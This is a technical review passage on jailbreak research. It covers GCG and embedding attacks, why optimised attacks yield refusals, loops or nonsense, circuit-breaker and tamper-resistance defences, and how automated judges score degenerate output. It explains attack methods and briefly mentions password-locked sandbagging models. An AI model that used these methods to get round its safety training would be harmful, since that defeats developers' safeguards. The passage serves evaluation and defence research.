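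The gap in the loss also makes a failed attack weaker evidence that a model is robust. Geisler and colleagues replaced the usual loss with one that scores how harmful complete responses are. This roughly doubled GCG's success rate on Llama 3 8B and raised it from 2% to 50% against circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's internal state. Zhu and colleagues kept the usual form of the loss but chose target strings that each model tended to follow with a full answer, which raised success on Llama 3 from 16% to 70%. In both cases, the earlier rate was low more because the attack was poorly aimed than because the model was robust.

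### Why a low loss can still produce a refusal

A search can also lower the loss without making the target string appear. Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, plotted the loss of the suffixes that GCG tried on Llama-2-7B-Chat for one request. Suffixes with a lower loss were more likely to succeed, but some failed, and many with a higher loss succeeded.

To find out why some low-loss suffixes had failed, researchers gave the model each suffix, fed it the target string one token at a time, and recorded how highly it ranked the correct next token. The model ranked the later tokens at or near the top but the first token much lower, and its own answers tended to begin with a word such as "Sorry".

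The loss is summed over all positions in the target string, so it can be the same whether or not the first token is likely. For a ten-token target, one suffix might give "Sure" a probability of 5% and each later token 99%, while another gives every token 73%. Both have a loss of about 3.1. With greedy decoding, the second suffix produces the whole target string, because each of its tokens is the most probable choice. The first suffix produces a refusal if "Sorry" is the most probable first token. The high probabilities of the later tokens then make no difference, because they apply only after "Sure".

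Liao and Sun connect this to exposure bias, a known mismatch between scoring a model on supplied text and letting it continue from its own output. They also gave the first few tokens more weight in the loss, but this did not eliminate the failures. Either the first token is only part of the problem, or it is hard to change through the search.

Their explanation accounts for refusals but not for loops or nonsense. Zhu and colleagues make a similar distinction, since they were interested in failures that came after the model had produced the target string.

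GCG normally keeps only the suffix with the lowest loss. When Liao and Sun kept every suffix the search tried, the success rate over 30 requests rose from 20% to about 77%. A request counted as a success if any of its suffixes worked, so part of the rise comes from making many more attempts. Rare judge errors probably do not explain most of the rise, because each successful request had more than 12,000 working suffixes on average.

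### When an attack runs for too long

Attacks on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model, provide the clearest evidence that optimising an attack can lead to repetitive output. An attacker with a copy of the model can adjust these numbers directly instead of choosing tokens, so the search can move in very small steps and reach inputs that do not correspond to any text.

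In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) added adjustable embeddings to a request but left the request unchanged, because they feared that altering it would overfit the attack and lower the quality of the text. An overfitted attack meets the narrow goal of the search at the expense of what the attacker wants. Even with this precaution, they found that the last version of an attack was less successful on new requests than earlier versions were.

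*Continuous Embedding Attacks via Clipped Inputs in Jailbreaking Large Language Models* (2024) took the riskier course and optimised the entire input, with no readable request in it. The only sign of the attacker's wishes was the target string, which ended with the words "Step 1" to prompt a list of instructions. The researchers attacked a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, used greedy decoding, and sorted its responses into five patterns:

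| Pattern | What the model produced |
|---|---|
| Random output | Incoherent text with no apparent meaning |
| Repetitions | The same material again and again |
| Irrelevant text | Sentences unconnected with the target string |
| Refusal to answer | The target string, then a refusal |
| Jailbreak text | The target string, then relevant further information |

Only the last pattern counts as a success. To identify it automatically, the researchers checked that a response began with the target string, contained no refusal phrase, and repeated no more than 50% of its tokens after that string.

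The third condition excludes most loops, which a list of refusal phrases would let through. But a long coherent answer might also exceed the limit, because coherent answers reuse common words and punctuation. A response could also pass all three conditions by opening with the target string and continuing with varied nonsense, although the study states that the conditions exclude everything except jailbreak text.

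The researchers applied this test after 100, 500 and 1,000 steps of the search. The search started from real token embeddings, random vectors drawn from around the average token embedding, or an equal mix of the two.

| Input length in tokens | Starting input | 100 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Real tokens | 75% | 87% | 85% |
| 1 | Random vectors | 68% | 90% | 88% |
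| 40 | Real tokens | 77% | 53% | 58% |
| 40 | Random vectors | 78% | 68% | 60% |
| 40 | Half of each | 83% | 70% | 62% |
| 100 | Real tokens | 67% | 42% | 27% |
| 100 | Random vectors | 72% | 38% | 18% |
| 100 | Half of each | 65% | 40% | 30% |

For inputs of length 100 that started from random vectors, the success rate fell from 72% after 100 steps to 18% after 1,000, while it rose for inputs of length 1. The attacks with the longest inputs, which give the search the most numbers to adjust, deteriorated most.

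A success rate can fall in this way because it depends on two things:

success rate = P(target string appears) × P(the rest passes the test, given that it appears)

The search raises the first factor, how often the target string appears, but does nothing to protect the second, how often the attack succeeds once it has appeared. The study reports only the overall success rates, which were 72% after 100 steps and 18% after 1,000. To use invented factors, these could be 80% × 90% and 100% × 18%. If those factors were right, the model refused whenever the target string did not appear, and every other failure were a loop, a judge that checked only for refusal phrases would have reported a rise from 80% to 100%. A longer attack can therefore look weaker or stronger depending on how the judge treats repetition.

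The search overshoots partly because its steps do not shrink as the loss approaches zero. Each step changes every number in the input by the same fixed amount, in whichever direction lowers the loss, so an input can move up to ten times as far in 1,000 steps as in 100. It may end up far from the embedding of any real token, in a region where the model has had no training.

The study's remedy supports this account. After each step, the researchers capped each number's distance from the average token at a fixed limit. With the best limits they tried, the success rate after 1,000 steps rose from 62% to 83% for inputs of length 40 and from 30% to 60% for length 100.

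It is less certain why the result is repetition in particular. One plausible explanation, which none of these studies tested directly, is that an input optimised to make a few words extremely probable continues to favour them after the model has written them. Once the model repeats a phrase, each repetition can make the next more likely. The researchers observed repetition after many optimisation steps and attributed it to overfitting, but they did not report how many responses fell into each of the five patterns. Refusals, irrelevant text and random output could therefore account for some of the drop from 72% to 18%.

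Schwinn and colleagues also show that a lower loss doesn't always mean worse text. In their attack on Llama 2, lower losses went with more toxic responses, as an attacker would want. The responses of all their models also had lower perplexity under attack. This is evidence against widespread garbling, but it doesn't rule out loops, which also have low perplexity.

Zou and colleagues found a different kind of overfitting in GCG. They optimised a suffix on several open models and tested it on others as the search progressed. Success on the other models rose during the first half of the run and then began to fall, while the loss on the original models kept dropping slowly. The suffix had become too specialised to the original models. Diagnosing degenerate output therefore requires reading the responses, because a success rate can also fall for this reason.

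### Suffixes that dominate the model's attention

Studies of the internals of models under attack suggest another possible route to degenerate output. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, created 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma 2 2B and combined them with 741 harmful requests. They focused on the chat template tokens, the fixed markers that separate the user's message from the model's answer. These are the last tokens the model processes before it begins to write.

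When the researchers blocked information from flowing from the suffix to these markers, almost all of the successful attacks they sampled failed. Blocking the flow to later tokens only occasionally made an attack fail. In a second experiment, they replaced the attention output at the markers in failed attacks with the output from a successful attack on the same request, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

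They also measured how much the suffix contributes at the last marker. At each layer of the network, the attention output there is a sum of contributions from all the earlier tokens. If a is the suffix's contribution and t is the total, its dominance is

D = (a · t) / (t · t)

where the dot is the product of two vectors. The scores of all the tokens add up to 1, so a score of 0.8 means that the suffix supplies 80% of the output, measured in the direction of the total. GCG suffixes scored about 1.5 times as high as other kinds of added text, including handwritten jailbreaks. In some layers the suffix supplied nearly all of the output, while the contribution of the harmful request almost vanished. The suffixes that worked on the most requests were also the most dominant.

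A model barely affected by the request might lapse into repetition or nonsense, but this is still a hypothesis. Ben-Tov and colleagues did not count degenerate responses. They measured success with a classifier that grades the quality of harmful answers, and by that measure strong dominance went with more successful attacks, the opposite of what a simple link with degeneration would predict. Testing the hypothesis would require comparing dominance with the share of degenerate responses.

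One of their results qualifies the account of the loss given above. The researchers wrote a compliant opening into the model's answer and compared the effect of GCG suffixes with that of a meaningless suffix. Many GCG suffixes still made a harmful continuation more likely, although the search had optimised only the opening. A suffix can therefore affect the rest of the response, even though the loss does not control how.

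### Suffix and prefix attacks on a diffusion model

Most language models generate text from left to right, but a diffusion language model starts with a row of masked positions and fills in many of them at once over several rounds. Neyroud and Corley (2026), in *GCG Attack on a Diffusion LLM*, adapted GCG to LLaDA, an open diffusion model. They attacked 50 requests in three ways. The prefix attack replaced a few words of the request itself. The two suffix attacks appended a string to the request, one starting from random tokens and the other from a suffix made with a left-to-right model.

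Neyroud and Corley sorted the output into six types:

| Output type | More common under |
|---|---|
| Successful harmful answer | Prefix attack |
| Refusal | Prefix attack |
| Skeletal: headings or numbered steps with no content | Prefix attack |
| Repetitive | Suffix attacks |
| Nonsensical | Suffix attacks |
| Readable but unrelated | Suffix attacks |

They give no counts for the types, so the size of the difference is unknown. They believe that suffixes made of many unrelated tokens confused the model. The result fits this explanation, but the comparison changed several things at once, since the suffix attacks ran for more steps and added much more unnatural text than the prefix attack. The model was also a base version without instruction training, so a chat model may behave differently.

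The loss was again a poor guide to whether an attack succeeded. For one request, Neyroud and Corley list ten altered versions with their losses and outputs. The only success had the third-highest loss, while the two versions with the lowest losses produced refusals. Four of the other outputs repeated a word, a list item or the request itself. The model type may explain part of the mismatch, because a diffusion model's loss is estimated from random samples and varies between calculations.

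Neyroud and Corley report that the unaltered model gave a "refusal response" to 93.65% of the requests in their dataset, but they use that term for any output that isn't harmful. Loops and nonsense would count as refusals under this definition, so the figure does not show how often the model actually refused.

### Inputs that cause loops or early stops on purpose

Research on attacks that waste computing power gives more direct evidence that an input can cause degenerate output. An attacker who makes a model write until it reaches the length limit raises the operator's costs and slows the service for other users. Researchers who want to prevent this have built inputs that do it, and they measure looping, which jailbreak studies seldom do.

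Random tokens can cause a loop without careful optimisation. In *Breaking the Loop*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-2-7B-chat strings of randomly chosen tokens until a response reached 2,000 tokens. With eight-token strings, this took about 390 attempts on average. They read the responses that reached the limit and found repeated content in all of them, often with small changes such as a new file name each time. By comparison, a request for a long story produced only about 400 tokens.

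Adversarial suffixes often look like random strings, so some loops in jailbreak tests may be a reaction to strange text in general. If one string in 390 causes a loop, a search that tries 192,000 strings per request, as one of Liao and Sun's did, would produce nearly 500 loops per request by chance. The rate may be different when the string follows a readable request, which Yu and colleagues did not test. Their search for inputs that cause loops was far more efficient than random sampling and found 2,388 of them across eight models, including GPT-4o.

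Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition Through Residual Stream Dynamics*, tested defences against attacks meant to cause looping in three models that accept both images and text. Without a defence, prompts from a GCG-based search made the models loop in 76% to 100% of responses, and altered images did so in 88% to 100%. The kind of search used to find a compliant opening can thus find loops reliably when looping is the goal. These results don't show that a search for compliance causes loops equally often by accident.

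The same tests show why the loop rate alone can mislead. Under the GCG-based prompts, LLaVA-7B looped in 76% of responses and wrote about 3,100 tokens on average. A rule that forbids repeated sequences eliminated the loops but cut the average response to 7 tokens. The researchers' own method, which dampens some internal activity in an early layer, also eliminated the loops and left responses of about 5 tokens on average. Text that short could be a brief reply or a meaningless fragment, so the absence of loops does not prove that the model recovered.

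There is less evidence that attacks can deliberately make a model stop early. In *When LLMs Copy to Think*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models that tend to copy names from the computer code they analyse into their reasoning. They searched for a name that would derail the model once copied. In a preliminary test on one 1.5-billion-parameter model, they could cause both loops and an immediate end-of-sequence token when the search ignored how the name in the code affected the rest of the model's reasoning. When the search included this effect, their attempts to cause early stopping consistently failed, but they report no such failure for loops. In a separate example with an 8-billion-parameter model, one planted name caused a loop whether the user asked the model to find vulnerabilities in the code, summarise it or repair it. The preliminary test shows that an input can in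 principle make a model stop too soon, but not that this happens often under realistic conditions.

To find out whether a jailbreak attack caused degenerate output, the same model must also be tested without the attack. In tests by Wolf and colleagues, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B gave degenerate responses to 24% of requests without any attack, and to 22% and 24% under two attacks. The attacks evidently did not raise the rate, and the fine-tuning was the likely cause. A Gemma 3 4B model with the same kind of fine-tuning gave degenerate responses to 6% of requests under one attack and 41% under another, so the choice of attack made a large difference for that model.

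## Defences that work by disrupting the model's output

Some defences deliberately alter a model so that it produces degenerate output, rather than a refusal, when it begins to write harmful content or when someone retrains it to do so. Such a model can score very well in a jailbreak test, but the score may come from garbled text, which a weak attack or a broken model can also produce.

### How circuit breakers work

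Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known defence of this kind, the circuit breaker, in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. They argue that refusal training leaves a model's harmful abilities intact, so an attack that gets past the refusal can still reach them. Their method instead changes the model's internal representations (the lists of numbers each layer computes for each token) when the model processes harmful content.

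The training uses two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and harmful answers, which the researchers generated with an uncensored model. The retain set contains text that the model should process as before, including ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound harmful. For Llama-3-8B, which already refuses many requests, the researchers added refusals to the retain set. They also removed the requests from some of the harmful examples, because a harmful request would have put the model into a refusing state and they wanted to disrupt compliance.

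During training, the researchers compare the modified model with a frozen copy of the original. For a harmful text x_s, the rerouting loss is

L_s = ReLU(cos(h(x_s), h′(x_s)))

where h is the representation in the original model and h′ the representation in the modified one. Cosine similarity is 1 when two representations point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The ReLU function turns negative values into 0. The two models start out identical, so the loss starts at 1, and it reaches 0 once the new representation is at right angles to the old one. Turning it any further brings no benefit.

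For a text x_r from the retain set, the retain loss is the distance between the two representations:

L_r = ‖h(x_r) − h′(x_r)‖₂

The total loss is a weighted sum of the rerouting and retaining losses. During training, the rerouting weight falls to half its starting value, while the retaining weight rises from almost zero to that same value. Training takes 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one GPU.

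The rerouting loss pushes harmful representations away from their original form without setting a target for them. Zou and colleagues describe the aim as sending harmful processing towards "incoherent or refusal representations", but the formula does not favour refusal over incoherence. They mention steering the model towards refusal or the end-of-sequence token instead, but left both ideas to future work. Steering towards the end-of-sequence token would presumably produce truncated or blank answers.

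The disruption can begin before the model writes anything. When Zou and colleagues supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the model's representations usually changed sharply while it was still reading that opening. When they disguised a key word in the opening, a Mistral model's representations changed only after it had begun to write. They report that a model under attack often starts a harmful answer but "switches to meaningless outputs" before it reveals anything dangerous.

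### What the original tests measured

Zou and colleagues tested two models under nine attacks and with no attack, using HarmBench's trained judge and checking its labels by hand.

| Test | Llama-3-8B | With circuit breakers | Mistral-7B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix (GCG) | 44.5% | 2.5% | 88.7% | 11.2% |
| Supplied compliant opening | 84.9% | 3.3% | 95.0% | 4.9% |
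| Optimised embeddings | 80.4% | 9.6% | 92.1% | 15.7% |
| Average of all ten conditions | 38.1% | 3.8% | 76.7% | 9.8% |
| Conversation quality (MT-Bench) | 8.05 | 8.00 | 7.60 | 7.53 |

The percentages are attack success rates, and MT-Bench scores ordinary conversation out of 10. The second row fits the researchers' argument about refusals best. Writing the compliant opening into the answer takes the model past the point where it would normally refuse. The original Llama-3-8B then complied in 84.9% of cases, but the version with circuit breakers almost never did.

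The researchers also sent the models 500 harmless requests from real users. With circuit breakers, the refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3-8B and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral-7B. The researchers counted refusal phrases for the original models, but for the models with circuit breakers they also used perplexity, which can expose garbled text. The 6.2% may therefore include both polite refusals and garbled text, and the published figure does not separate them.

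### A re-test of the embedding attack

In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) doubted the low success rates of attacks using optimised embeddings. In other areas of machine learning, an attacker who can adjust a model's inputs without limit nearly always succeeds, so a rate of 9.6% suggested a fault in the attack.

They found a flaw in the original attack's starting point, a row of "x" tokens. The attack adjusted the tokens' embeddings until the model produced the target string, but the model then continued with more rows of "x". A judge would be right to label such a response a failure, but that failure is weak evidence that the defence works, because a better attack might have obtained a real answer.

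Schwinn and Geisler replaced the optimiser, which was very sensitive to its step size, with one that uses only the sign of each gradient. They also started from a readable instruction instead of the row of "x" tokens. They collected a response after every five steps of the attack, up to 20 responses per request, and counted the request as a success if any of those responses worked.

| Embedding attack | Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers |
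|---|---|---|
| Original version | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimiser and starting text | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with up to 20 responses per request | 100% | 100% |

Because they introduced the new optimiser and starting text together, the results do not show how much of the rise from 9.6% to 51.7% came from removing the rows of "x". The final step to 100% also reflects the larger number of attempts per request. The extra attempts are justified in practice because an attacker can keep the best of many responses, and collecting responses during optimisation avoids relying on the last version of the attack, which may be overfitted.

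To check whether the judge had inflated the results, Schwinn and Geisler read 20 randomly chosen responses. They found one false positive, which did not affect the result for that request because other responses to it were real successes. Among 20 responses that the judge had rejected, they found three successes. They conclude that the judge probably did not overstate the success rate. The samples are small, and one error in 20 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 25%. However, a false positive changes a request's result only if none of the other responses to that request succeeded.

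The same attack also reached 100% on three models without circuit breakers. The re-test shows that the defence fails against an attacker who has the model's weights and can adjust its embeddings freely, but not whether circuit breakers make that attacker's work harder. The re-test did not include adversarial suffixes, so it does not overturn the results for them.

### Later tests with conversations and harmless requests

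An attack can also succeed without triggering the disruption. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) tested Crescendo, an attack that starts with innocent questions and builds on the model's own answers. Crescendo succeeded in 54.2% of attempts against Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers, only slightly less often than against the original model. The average success rate in Zou and colleagues' single-message tests was 3.8%.

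The two figures come from different judges and different numbers of attempts, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their automated judge sometimes disagreed with their own definition of success. They therefore carried out five successful attacks by hand and studied the model's representations of the final answers. These representations mostly resembled those of the retain set when the model processed an answer with the whole conversation, but moved towards those of the circuit breaker set when the same answer followed a direct harmful request. The training had disrupted harmful content in its usual form, and a gradual conversation gave the content a different form.

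These defences can also make the opposite error and disrupt harmless content. *AnchorRep* measured how often defended models gave garbled answers to requests from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that touch on sensitive subjects. Circuit breakers garbled 77.1% of the answers from Llama-3-8B and 22.1% of those from Mistral-7B.

The damage barely showed up in standard measures. Llama-3-8B's MT-Bench score fell by 0.18, and its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by 1.6 points. Its measured refusal rate on OR-Bench fell by 48.6 points because garbled answers contain no refusal. A tester who looked only at refusals would have concluded that the defence had made the model much more willing to help with harmless requests.

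The choice of requests probably explains part of the gap between Zou and colleagues' figure of 6.2% for harmless requests and the 77.1% on OR-Bench. Zou and colleagues took their requests from everyday conversations, while OR-Bench consists of requests that are easy to mistake for harmful ones. A model's representations of such requests are the most likely to resemble those of the circuit breaker set. Differences between the detectors, or between the copies of the defended model, could also account for some of the gap.

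*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) suggests one reason multiple-choice tests miss the problem. It studied models that perform below their ability unless the prompt contains a password, including some strengthened with circuit breakers. The circuit breakers' rerouting corrupts longer passages of text, but a multiple-choice test scores only one token, so a model can pass it and still be unable to write a coherent paragraph.

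Designers can reduce garbling by training the model to represent all unsafe requests similarly. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adds a loss term for this, intended to produce consistent refusals instead of random output. In *AnchorRep*'s tests, the method garbled 0.1% of OR-Bench answers from Llama-3-8B and 10.0% from Mistral-7B, but it also raised the refusal rate on these harmless requests by 9.2 and 9.9 percentage points, respectively.

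*AnchorRep*'s own defence steers harmful representations towards refusal and penalises changes on harmless text. It garbled none of the OR-Bench answers from the five models tested, but when applied a quarter of the way through Mistral-7B's layers instead of halfway, it garbled 12.2%. These figures come from the developers of a competing method and should be checked independently, but they suggest that a defence can alter a model's representations without making it incoherent.

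### Models that collapse when someone retrains them

Anyone who can download a model's weights can also fine-tune it on harmful examples. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) found that circuit breakers gave no protection against this. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 84.8% of the time against Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary version.

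Their alternative, TAR, rehearses the attack during training. At each step the researchers fine-tune a copy of the model as an attacker would, measure how well the safeguard survives, and adjust the original model to make it survive better. When the aim is to withhold knowledge relevant to weapons, the measure of survival is the entropy of the attacked model's predictions:

H = −Σ_v P(v) log P(v)

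Entropy is highest when every token in the vocabulary is equally probable. A model in that state would write random tokens, so the training pushes the attacked model towards garbled text on the protected subject.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the protected model with multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%. After the attacks, it scored 35.2% on biosecurity questions, compared with 70.5% for the unprotected model, and it scored 27.1% on chemical questions and 28.6% on cybersecurity questions. These scores don't measure whether the attacked model would write nonsense or readable but wrong answers. The protection also lowered accuracy on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points before any attack. A related version meant to protect refusals, which used a different loss, reduced the attack success rate after fine-tuning from 72.5% to 63.9%, but the MT-Bench score fell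 from 8.1 to 6.3.

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, aimed for general collapse with a method called SEAM. Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters in small steps that lower its loss on the training examples. If g_a is the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and g_b the gradient on harmless ones, a small step of size η on harmful examples changes the harmless loss by about

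−η (g_a · g_b)

SEAM trains the model so that the gradients for harmful answers and for everything else point in opposite directions. Each step towards harmful answers therefore makes the model worse at everything else. The method also raises the model's initial loss on harmful examples, so an attacker has to take more of these steps.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2-7B on harmful examples with increasing intensity. Harmfulness is a classifier's score out of 100. Accuracy is the average score on four tests of general ability, and the original model averaged 51.6%.

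| Harmful fine-tuning | Harmfulness without SEAM | Accuracy without SEAM | Harmfulness with SEAM | Accuracy with SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 47.3 | 51.7% | 2.6 | 47.9% |
| Moderate | 77.5 | 50.6% | 3.1 | 42.7% |
| Strong | 78.8 | 49.8% | 0.2 | 25.8% |
| Strongest | 79.5 | 50.2% | 0.0 | 26.6% |

SEAM's low harmfulness scores have two causes. In the published examples, the protected model still wrote clear refusals after moderate fine-tuning, but after strong fine-tuning it produced strings of common words such as "the", "to" and "can", mixed with punctuation. Only the accuracy column distinguishes these outcomes. The collapse was hard to reverse, as further training on 10,000 examples raised accuracy to 25.8% at best.

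Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if harmfulness exceeds 10 and accuracy exceeds 30%, so a collapsed model always counts as a success for the defence. None of the fine-tuning attacks in their main comparison on Llama 2-7B met both conditions, but two attacks on other models did. A 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model reached a harmfulness of 17.5 and an accuracy of 40.4%, and an 8-billion-parameter one reached 12.6 and 35.5%.

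The rule also applies to a puzzling result for Qwen2.5-3B, which scored 52.5 for harmfulness after strong fine-tuning, although its accuracy had fallen to 25.7%. The classifier tends to react to affirmative words such as "yes" and "sure", so it may have scored nonsense as compliance. A published recheck with GPT-4o found almost no harmful answers from the protected Llama 2-7B, but it did not include the Qwen model.

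SEAM protects only against fine-tuning. An attack that directly edits the model's weights to remove its tendency to refuse succeeded about 98% of the time, almost as often as without SEAM. Wang and colleagues also describe a related defence, CTRAP, which trains a model to generate a fixed token after simulated harmful fine-tuning, so that real harmful fine-tuning is meant to produce what is effectively a repetition loop.

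### Whether nonsense counts as a pass

The argument for counting nonsense as a pass is that, if the attack success rate measures how often an attacker obtains harmful help, a garbled response is a failed attack. The tests with a supplied compliant opening show that disruption can also work where refusal does not. When a model collapses under fine-tuning, this mainly harms the person who attempted the misuse. SEAM left ordinary use almost unchanged, and accuracy stayed at 50.8% even when a fifth of the fine-tuning examples were harmful.

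One objection is that any damage to the model, selective or not, can lower the attack success rate. Tamirisa and colleagues note that overwriting a model with noise would make it highly resistant to tampering but useless. The rate for harmful requests therefore means little unless the model is also tested on harmless ones. In *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too*, Mai, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested seven other defences, including input filters, added instructions and fine-tuning, and found that usefulness on ordinary questions also fell, by as much as 29%.

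Nonsense output may also depend on the decoding settings. A repetition loop that lasts to the length limit under greedy decoding may end at a higher temperature or with a stronger repetition penalty, and a harmful answer could follow. Refusals can also vary between samples, but a refusal at least reflects behaviour that the developers trained. With a loop, the tester has to find out whether the model can no longer produce the harmful answer or only failed to produce it under one setting. This is a reason to test several settings, not evidence that circuit breakers fail in this way.

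Garbled output also leaves users with legitimate questions about medicine or computer security unable to tell whether the model has declined to answer, misunderstood the question or malfunctioned. A refusal would let them rephrase the question or look elsewhere.

A test can record whether the model withheld harmful content separately from whether it behaved well. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does this by labelling gibberish separately from "safe_coherent", which requires an explicit refusal when the request is harmful. Another label covers incoherent responses that still contain harmful elements, since a model may reveal something useful before its text breaks down. Under this approach, nonsense counts as a failed attack and a flaw in the product when the request is harmful, and as a failure of the defence when the request is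 harmless.

Zou and colleagues suggest a way to keep the protection without showing the user nonsense. The model's internal representations change sharply when a circuit breaker takes effect, so a probe (a small classifier that reads those representations) could detect the change and stop the model. The system could then display a message that the request was flagged as harmful.

The researchers tested a similar idea on models without circuit breakers. A probe checked each token as the model wrote, and if it flagged any as harmful, the system replaced the answer with a refusal. They set the probe's sensitivity so that it interrupted harmless requests about as often as circuit breakers did. Across four attacks and a condition with no attack, the better of two probes reduced the average success rate on Llama-3-8B from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers. On Mistral-7B it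 reduced the rate from 80.6% to 14.3%, compared with 11.2% for circuit breakers.

Using a readable refusal therefore reduced protection by only a few percentage points in these tests. But the attacks did not target the probe, and an attacker who knew about it could search for inputs that produce a harmful answer without triggering it.

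## How automated judges label degenerate output

Whether a blank, repetitive or garbled response counts as a successful attack depends on the judge. Anyone can work out a keyword-matching judge's label from its rule, but the label from a judge that uses a trained model also depends on how the model handles text unlike most of its training data.

The table shows how seven kinds of judge label three of the invented replies to the blue-box request: the blank one, the looping one ("Sure, the box the box the box the box the box") and the garbled one ("latch ;; verdant 7) unto lid-of }} copper whereas"). "Expected" marks the label a judge should give if its model applies the definition correctly.

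| Judge | Blank | Looping | Garbled | What determines the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-word matching | Success | Success | Success | The rule alone |
| Word matching with a ten-character minimum | Failure | Success | Success | The rule alone |
| Safety classifier | Failure expected | Uncertain | Uncertain | The trained model |
| HarmBench classifier | Failure expected | Failure expected | Failure expected | The trained model |
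| Single-verdict language model | Failure expected | Failure expected | Failure expected | The prompt and the model |
| StrongREJECT rubric | Failure expected | Failure expected | Failure expected | Explicit instructions, if the model follows them |
| JADES sub-questions | Failure expected | Failure expected | Failure expected | Several model decisions, then a fixed sum |

### Word matching

Refusal-word matching counts all three replies as jailbreaks because none contains a phrase from its list. PandaGuard (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing attacks and defences, uses a variant that checks only how a response begins. A response scores 0 if it opens with one of 30 phrases, such as "I'm sorry". Any other response, including a blank one, scores 10, the score for a complete jailbreak.

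The label can also depend on which words a loop repeats. A judge can label "The box the box the box" a successful jailbreak and "I cannot I cannot I cannot" a failed one, although generation broke down the same way in both.

*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* uses a word-matching judge with a ten-character minimum that catches blank replies. The judge also treats error messages and blocks by the model's provider as refusals. This keeps technical faults out of the success count but mixes them with refusals that the model wrote.

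Word matching can still rank models fairly well. The same study also had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response gave substantive help. Across 79 models, the word list produced higher success rates than GPT-4o-mini, but the two methods ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.87 (1 would be an identical order).

Agreement was far worse in PandaGuard's tests of 49 models. Shen and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

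κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa between the word rule and three language-model judges was 0.071 to 0.126, which is close to chance. A response counted as a success for a language model only if the model scored it 10 out of 10, which made disagreement more likely. The two findings are compatible, because a judge can mislabel many individual responses but still rank the models correctly if it overstates every model's success rate by a similar amount.

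### Trained classifiers

Safety classifiers, such as OpenAI's moderation tool and Meta's Llama Guard, estimate whether a text contains harmful content. A blank reply has no content to flag. The label for a loop or garbled text probably depends on its words, so a loop of threats is more likely to be flagged than a loop of "the box". Chu, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *JADES* that harmful text can also be unrelated to the attacker's request.

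*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) gives an example close to degenerate output. The model enthusiastically agrees to a harmful request, then only repeats the request in fragments. The moderation tool and GPT-4 Judge, a language model that rates harmfulness, both scored this response as fully jailbroken, while StrongREJECT, the paper's own judge, scored it 0.

The HarmBench classifier, a version of Llama 2 13B trained by Mazeika and colleagues, has a narrower task. It reads a description of a harmful behaviour alongside the response and decides whether the response is an instance of that behaviour. None of the three replies explains how to open the box, so it should reject all three. But the classifier learned this distinction from examples, and no written rule guarantees the label. Trained judges can mislabel text that no human would mistake for an answer, as the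 classifier from 2023 did when it accepted responses made up only of special tokens.

### Language models that give a single verdict

Many testers instead give a general-purpose language model the request, the response and some instructions, and ask for one verdict. The instructions differ in how directly they deal with degenerate output. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) describes two examples. JailbreakBench's judge assesses the whole response against fixed criteria. JailbreakRadar's judge requires the response to add something of substance beyond repeating the prompt, to offer requested information or at least show willingness to provide it, and to stay relevant to the request. The looping reply shows willingness ("Sure") and mentions the box, but it fails because it adds nothing of substance.

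PandaGuard's language-model judges rate responses from 1 to 10, and their instructions assign a 1 to irrelevant responses as well as refusals, so all three replies should get a 1. Only a 10 counts as a successful jailbreak. This also prevents some errors, because a garbled reply wrongly rated 6 would still count as a failure.

A judge that gives a single verdict can let one feature of a response outweigh the rest. Chu and colleagues list typical mistakes by such judges, including accepting a numbered list whose steps contain no useful information and being misled by text carried over from the jailbreak prompt. Garbled output often has the same features, since it may open with "Sure", use words from the request or keep the layout of a list. Judges could plausibly mislabel it for this reason, but Chu and colleagues do not measure how often this happens with degenerate text.

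### StrongREJECT's rubric

StrongREJECT breaks the verdict into three ratings. The judge decides whether the response is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0), and rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is, each from 1 to 5. Subtracting 1 from a rating and dividing by 4 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is the average of the two rescaled ratings, or 0 for a refusal:

z = (1 − r) × [(s − 1)/4 + (c − 1)/4] / 2 = (1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8

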